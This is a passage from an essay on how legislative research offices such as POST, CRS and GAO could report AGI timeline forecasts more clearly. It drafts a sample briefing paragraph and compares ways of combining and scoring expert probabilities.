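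CRS and GAO could publish their own probability for a narrowly defined AI event if they had the staff to defend it. Under its current practice, POST could only report other people's probabilities and say which had more evidence behind them.

Any of them would be safer if a committee asked for the estimate in writing, since the analyst would then be answering Congress or Parliament rather than volunteering an opinion. Committees have shown little sign of asking, even about the more practical question of money. In July 2026 Elmendorf told The Center Square that he had seen no sign of Congress grappling with how AI would affect federal taxes and spending.

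## How a better-calibrated passage would read

An office could improve on "experts disagree" by reporting other people's forecasts more fully, which would not require a new mandate or a forecast of its own. The two sentences below combine wording that POST, METR and others have used.

> Experts disagree about whether and when AGI will arrive. Some industry leaders believe it could come within a few years, while others think it is decades away or may never be possible.

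The next passage could replace them in a POSTnote. It follows the rules of POST, which has the least freedom of the three offices to draw conclusions, so it attributes every forecast to a named person or group. A published version would also include references.

> **When might AGI arrive? (as of 5 December 2026)** Here AGI means an AI system on sale that outperforms top professionals at 90% or more of the tasks in every desk-based occupation, at no more than five times their cost. In May 2026 the non-profit METR found that an AI model could complete software tasks that take an expert about three hours, with an 80% success rate. Few such measurements cover other work. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind put the chance of AGI by 2030, on his own definition, at about 50% in July 2025. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote in January 2026 that "powerful AI" could be one or two years away, or considerably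 more. Both companies gain if investors believe them. Hassabis's 2025 forecast on mathematics was nearly right, and Amodei's forecast on software work can be checked in January 2027. On a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert in spring 2026 gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If they do, the median date was 2050, with a one-in-four chance of a date before 2039 and the same chance of one after 2065. In 2026 AI achieved a result in mathematics that the panel had thought 10% likely by 2027. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a 10% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047. Asked about every occupation instead, they gave a 50% chance by 2116. Projecting from current trends, one forecaster at the AI Futures Project, which proposes AI regulation, gives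 a 60% chance that by January 2030 a leading AI company would rather lose its software engineers than its AI coding tools, if nothing slows development. Evidence that AI can reliably complete month-long projects, or similar gains outside software, would point to earlier dates. Stalled progress on longer tasks, or falling investment, would point to later ones. The next review is due in June 2027, or when the panel's median moves by five years.

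### The milestone and today's measurement

The definition comes first because the dates mean little without it. It shortens the one the Forecasting Research Institute gave its panel, which requires the AI to beat an employee at the 90th percentile of 2025 performance in every mainly non-physical occupation, across all sectors. METR's brief on AGI has a similar definition that adds projects lasting months, but it comes with no forecasts.

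The panel counts AGI as reached when more than half of the panellists agree that it exists. This makes the question possible to settle, but the 80% is a forecast of the panel's future opinion. Shortening it to "an 80% chance of AGI by 2100" misstates what the experts forecast. The panel's organisers made this kind of mistake with a different question in an earlier report, and corrected the wording after a critic pointed it out.

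METR's three-hour figure shows what AI could do on a known date, in units a legislator can understand without a technical background. The passage includes the success rate because an AI that fails one task in five still needs someone to check its work. It also identifies the tasks as software work, since progress there may not carry over to law or medicine.

The figure could be out of date in a passage dated December, because the longest such task had doubled in length within weeks that spring. An author writing seven months later should ask METR for the current number, and POST could do this when it sends the draft out for review.

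### Sorting the claims

*Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of forecasts published by 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that encourages people to work on AI risks, sorts forecasters into five groups and lists the strengths and weaknesses of each. Company leaders see the next generation of systems before anyone else, but they have a reason to exaggerate. Published researchers understand the technology, but few have practice at forecasting. In 2022 they expected AI to be able to write simple Python code by about 2027, and it could do so by 2024 at the latest. Groups of skilled forecasters have good records on near-term political events, but this may not help them predict something as unusual as AGI.

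The sorting is worth copying, but the table that presents it can mislead. It gives the year by which each group sees a 25% chance of AGI, which is 2026 for company leaders and 2047 for one group of superforecasters. The leaders' forecast dates from January 2025 and the superforecasters' from 2022, before ChatGPT changed many people's minds. The two groups also defined AGI differently, so some of the 21-year gap comes from when they were asked and what they were asked. The table also puts the 25% date for Metaculus, the forecasting site, at 2027, while the text above it gives a February 2026 figure of 2029. The rewritten passage therefore includes the date each forecast was made.

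A better-calibrated passage would leave out claims that no later event could show to be wrong. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* quotes Mark Zuckerberg of Meta saying that superintelligence is "in sight", which gives no date, probability or test. Hassabis's forecast of a 50% chance of AGI by 2030 can at least count for or against him if he makes enough forecasts of this kind.

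Trend extrapolations need the most explanation because their results depend on assumptions that a reader cannot see. The AI Futures Project forecasts the arrival of an Automated Coder, the milestone in the passage. Its preferred method starts from "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. One of the forecasters, Daniel, puts today's uplift at 2 and an Automated Coder's at 20, and assumes that the part above 1 doubles every five months. That part must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months.

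Daniel also gives a rough lower bound of 1.04 for today's uplift, based on a METR study whose figures METR thinks are too low. If uplift starts there and everything else stays the same, the part above 1 must grow from 0.04 to 19, which takes nearly nine doublings, or more than three and a half years. Much of the evidence for a higher starting figure, and for the speed of the doubling, comes from Anthropic employees' own estimates of how much AI helps them, which the forecasters think are probably too high.

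The 60% in the passage is from another forecaster, Brendan. The project's model gave him 70% by January 2030, and he lowered it because he thought the model was too confident. The project also says its dates assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Without the words "if nothing slows development", a legislator might conclude from the forecast that regulation would make no difference, when the forecasters deliberately left regulation out.

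### Ranges, records and a review date

Ideally each group would give a median and the 10th and 90th percentiles, the dates by which it sees a 10% and a 90% chance of AGI, but few do. The Forecasting Research Institute published the 25th and 75th percentiles, and the most quoted figures from the 2023 survey are for 10% and 50%. The passage includes only the published figures, since a 90th percentile made up by the office would be the office's own forecast attributed to someone else.

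Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the 2023 survey and recommended never reducing its forecasts to the year with a 50% chance of full automation. The shortest summary he accepts gives two points, such as a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. He combined the questions about tasks and occupations because he found that people had reported the tasks question's earlier dates far more widely. His combined 50% date is 2073, compared with 2047 for tasks alone. The passage prints both original results, which shows the reader how much the wording of the question matters.

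Adamczewski also notes that "experts disagree" can mean either that each expert is unsure or that experts are confident in opposite directions. A quarter of the researchers gave automation by 2048 at most a 1% chance, and another quarter gave it at least a 60% chance. A briefing with room for one more sentence should include that spread, because most researchers do not share the median view of 20%.

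The passage gives the record of each executive it quotes, because saying only that executives' dates have often been too early would attribute Elon Musk's missed deadlines to Hassabis and Amodei as well. It also gives the panel's record, including a result the panel had thought unlikely, so that readers do not treat the experts' later dates as the standard for judging everyone else's.

Near its end, the passage lists observations that should lead a member to revise the estimate. Another can be drawn from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. The median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2030, and the median superforecaster expected it by 2028. If it happens in 2027, both forecasts will have been too late, and a member could reasonably give both groups' AGI dates less weight.

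AI forecasts go out of date quickly, so a briefing that reports them needs a review date. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. The next quarterly update changed it only slightly. Because a single jump is a poor reason to rewrite a briefing, the passage sets a threshold of five years for the panel's median. POST does not normally update its briefings, but a note on the briefing's web page would be enough. CRS already revises its reports and issues new editions of its defence primer.

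### Why the passage has no average

An author should be slow to reduce four sets of forecasts to one number, even though a legislator may want one. Suppose a chief executive puts the chance of AGI by 2030 at 80%, an expert panel's median is 25% and a sceptical professor says 5%. "Estimates range from 5% to 80%" hides who gave each estimate. The simple average is 37%, which is higher than two of the three forecasts.

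Many forecasting researchers prefer the geometric mean of odds. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not, so a probability of 80% gives odds of 4, 25% gives one-third and 5% gives one-nineteenth. Multiplying the three odds gives about 0.07, and the cube root of that is 0.41. Dividing 0.41 by 1.41 converts the odds back into a probability of 29%.

| Method (invented forecasts) | 80%, 25% and 5% | 25% and 5% only |
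|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 37% | 15% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 29% | 12% |
| Median | 25% | 15% |

Replacing the simple average with the geometric mean lowers the answer by about 8 percentage points, while leaving out the executive lowers it by about 22. The choice of whom to include matters much more than the formula, and it requires judgment. Counting people instead of sources would change the answer again. If the panel had 300 members who all said 25%, the average over all 302 people would be about 25%, because the executive and the professor would barely affect it.

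Good evidence supports combining forecasts by their odds where the answers are known. Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, developed a method that averages the logarithms of the odds and then adjusts the result, and tested it on geopolitical forecasts from more than 1,300 people. Turner and colleagues (2014), in *Forecast Aggregation via Recalibration*, first corrected individual forecasts for over- or underconfidence and then averaged their log-odds. Their method improved accuracy by 26.7% over simple averaging and did better on 86% of the problems. But the correction needs a record of how each person's forecasts turned out, and no one has such a record for AGI.

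Others argue for the plain average, as the title of *Average probabilities, not log odds* suggests. Combining forecasts by the geometric mean of their odds can give chances that don't add up to 100%. Suppose one forecaster gives AGI an 80% chance before 2030, 10% between 2030 and 2050, and 10% later or never, and a second gives 10%, 10% and 80%. The plain averages are 45%, 10% and 45%, but the geometric means of the odds give 40%, 10% and 40%, which total only 90%.

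Adamczewski could not use the geometric mean on the 2023 survey because, for nearly every year, some researchers' forecasts were indistinguishable from 0% or 100%. A single forecast of zero makes the geometric mean zero, so one researcher who was certain that AGI is impossible would override everyone else. The simple average gives that researcher the same weight as the others, which suits a reader who thinks that one of the forecasters is right but cannot tell which.

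Since POST cannot publish its own conclusions, the passage keeps the forecasts separate. CRS or GAO could publish a combined figure if they chose the method beforehand and showed the result with and without forecasters who have money at stake.

### Keeping score

An office that publishes forecasts should be able to check later which forecasters were accurate. The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The invented forecasters would score as follows.

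| Forecast of AGI by 2030 | Score if it arrives | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Executive, 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| Panel, 25% | 0.56 | 0.06 |
| Professor, 5% | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| Simple average, 37% | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| Geometric mean of odds, 29% | 0.50 | 0.09 |

The individual scores average 0.50 if AGI arrives and 0.24 if it does not, and the simple average of the three forecasts scores better in both cases. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) explains that an averaged forecast never scores worse than the average of the individual scores, because the squared gap is convex and penalises one large error more than several small ones.

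The same proof does not cover the geometric mean of odds. If one person says 50% and another says 0.1%, the geometric mean of their odds gives a forecast of about 3%. If the event happens, that forecast's Brier score is 0.94, which is worse than the 0.62 average of the two people's own scores.

The score is a poor measure of skill on a single event, since the executive would beat the panel if AGI came by 2030 and lose badly otherwise, but it becomes informative over many questions. Suppose a forecaster gives ten different events a 30% chance each, and three of them happen. The average score is 0.21. Forecasting 10% each time would have scored 0.25, and forecasting 0% would have scored 0.30, so the forecaster whose 30% means three in ten gets the best score. The score is less useful for rare disasters. If the event does not happen, a 5% forecast scores 0.0025 and a 1% forecast scores 0.0001.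 That difference is negligible, even though the two forecasts could justify very different budgets.

An office can't score an AGI forecast for 2030 until then, but it can score the same forecasters on shorter-term questions, such as the panel's forecast of the longest software task that AI will complete by the end of 2026. Updating a page of these results for a few years would give analysts the track records they currently lack.

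### The International AI Safety Report and the expert panel

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), published in February, comes from the closest thing to an official body on this subject, a group whose advisory panel has members nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. It is written under the same constraints as a legislative office's work, because it makes no policy recommendations and governments with very different interests will read it. For AI capabilities by 2030, it presents four scenarios developed by the OECD.

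| Scenario | AI in 2030 | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Does some hours-long tasks quickly but unreliably | Airliner speeds, which levelled off after 1960 |
| Progress slows | A useful assistant | Antibiotic discovery after the 1960s |
| Progress continues | An expert collaborator on month-long digital projects | Moore's law in computer chips |
| Progress accelerates | A human-level remote worker | DNA sequencing from 2000 to 2020 |

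Legislative analysts could borrow a good deal from this. Bengio and colleagues give the events that would lead to each scenario, such as a fall in investment for the first or AI speeding up its own development for the fourth, so a legislator can follow the news and see which one is becoming more likely. The comparisons show that technologies have developed in all four ways. Bengio and colleagues also explain what the experts disagree about, mainly whether data and energy will run short and how much AI will speed up AI research, and end each section with the gaps in the evidence.

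But they call all four scenarios "plausible" and write that there is "little expert consensus on which trajectory is most likely". A reader might take this to mean that each has a 25% chance, though no evidence supports that. The fourth scenario is close to AGI by most definitions, so that reader would conclude that there is a one-in-four chance of AGI by 2030, which nobody had estimated. Leaving out probabilities is understandable, as it was for the Government Office for Science's five scenarios, because no set of probabilities would have satisfied all the contributors.

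The same section does give probabilities for a narrower question. Asked whether the next few years might see six years' worth of AI progress in two, AI forecasting experts gave a median of 20% and superforecasters 8%. When the question assumed that AI already outperformed human researchers on month-long projects, the superforecasters' estimate rose to 18%. The section reports the two groups' figures separately, and the second question shows how one observation would change the estimate. An office could do both when presenting AGI forecasts.

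The February edition also shows why a passage needs a review date. It puts the longest software task that AI could complete with 80% success at about 30 minutes, and says that on current trends AI would manage tasks of several hours by 2027. METR's three-hour result came three months after publication. Anyone who quotes the February figure in December 2026 without its date will greatly understate what AI can do. The report's editors have partly solved this problem by issuing a "key update" between the 2025 and 2026 editions.

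*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) is a better model for presenting numbers. It puts monthly questions to 339 experts from industry, academia and policy, to turn bold public claims into forecasts precise enough to be proved wrong. It reports the forecasts of experts, superforecasters and the public separately. Experts and superforecasters nearly agreed on AGI, with medians of 2050 and 2047, and printing both shows that the experts' date does not depend on a professional attachment to AI.

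### Length, staff, small panels and selective quotation

The rewritten passage has about 330 words, while a POSTnote with seven key issues allows about 300 for each. Cutting the 2023 survey, the oldest evidence in it, would bring it just under the limit. That still leaves nothing for the other things a briefing on AGI would have to cover, such as jobs or safety. Where the date of AGI is a side issue, an author could use two sentences:

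> In spring 2026, the median expert on one panel gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving this century. If it did arrive, they gave a 50% chance that it would be between 2039 and 2065. Some AI company leaders, whose firms benefit from predictions that AGI is near, say it could arrive by 2030.

This version is only 14 words longer than the composite it would replace, but it omits the definition and the detail that the panel was forecasting its own agreement. A footnote would have to supply both.

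Staff time is a more serious problem for POST than for CRS or GAO. A doctoral student on a three-month fellowship cannot rebuild this passage and then keep it current. One permanent staff member could maintain it for every briefing that mentions AGI and share it with the two parliamentary libraries. Most of the work would be checking a few regular publications twice a year.

AI forecasting tools might eventually reduce that work. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) reports one test in which an AI system had a Brier score of 0.108, against 0.111 for the median superforecaster. It does not accept such results as proof that any AI forecaster is as good as a superforecaster. An office would also be relying on an AI company's product to forecast when AI companies will succeed, which would be hard to defend before a sceptical committee. Using the tools only to find new surveys, and leaving the forecasts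 to people, would avoid that problem.

Small panels can give unreliable forecasts. In the 2022 tournament whose experts expected AI to succeed at the mathematical olympiad later than it did, some participants estimated the chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI existed. The median was 9% among AI specialists and 1% among superforecasters. About 30 superforecasters answered but only five specialists did, so one or two specialists changing their minds could have moved their group's median a long way. An author should state how many people answered and leave out groups that small.

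A change in who answers a survey can also look like a change of opinion. When the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question about AI's effect on society after nine months, it dealt with this by comparing the answers of the 264 experts and superforecasters who had taken part both times. An office that reports a change in a median forecast should check whether the same people changed their answers.

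The last objection is that members will quote only the number that suits them. A member who wants emergency legislation will say that AI researchers expect AGI by 2027, and one who opposes it will say 2116. An author can make this harder by putting the probability before the year and keeping the early and late dates in one sentence. It is more awkward to quote part of "a 10% chance by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047" than to take one date from a table with a column headed "earliest date".

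A member who quotes the 10th percentile by saying that researchers gave a one-in-ten chance by 2027 has reported them accurately, and may reasonably think that those odds justify a minor precaution. 80,000 Hours similarly argues that if 30% of experts say an aeroplane will explode and 70% say it won't, the lack of consensus is no reason to board. But refusing a flight is a small burden, and some of the measures that legislators are considering would impose much larger ones.

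A member misuses the forecast by dropping the "one in ten". Members already do something similar without numbers, as Baroness Berger did when she turned "some experts believe" into "is expected to emerge". If the Lords had had the rewritten passage that day, Lord Leong could have used it to answer her and then Lord Ranger.
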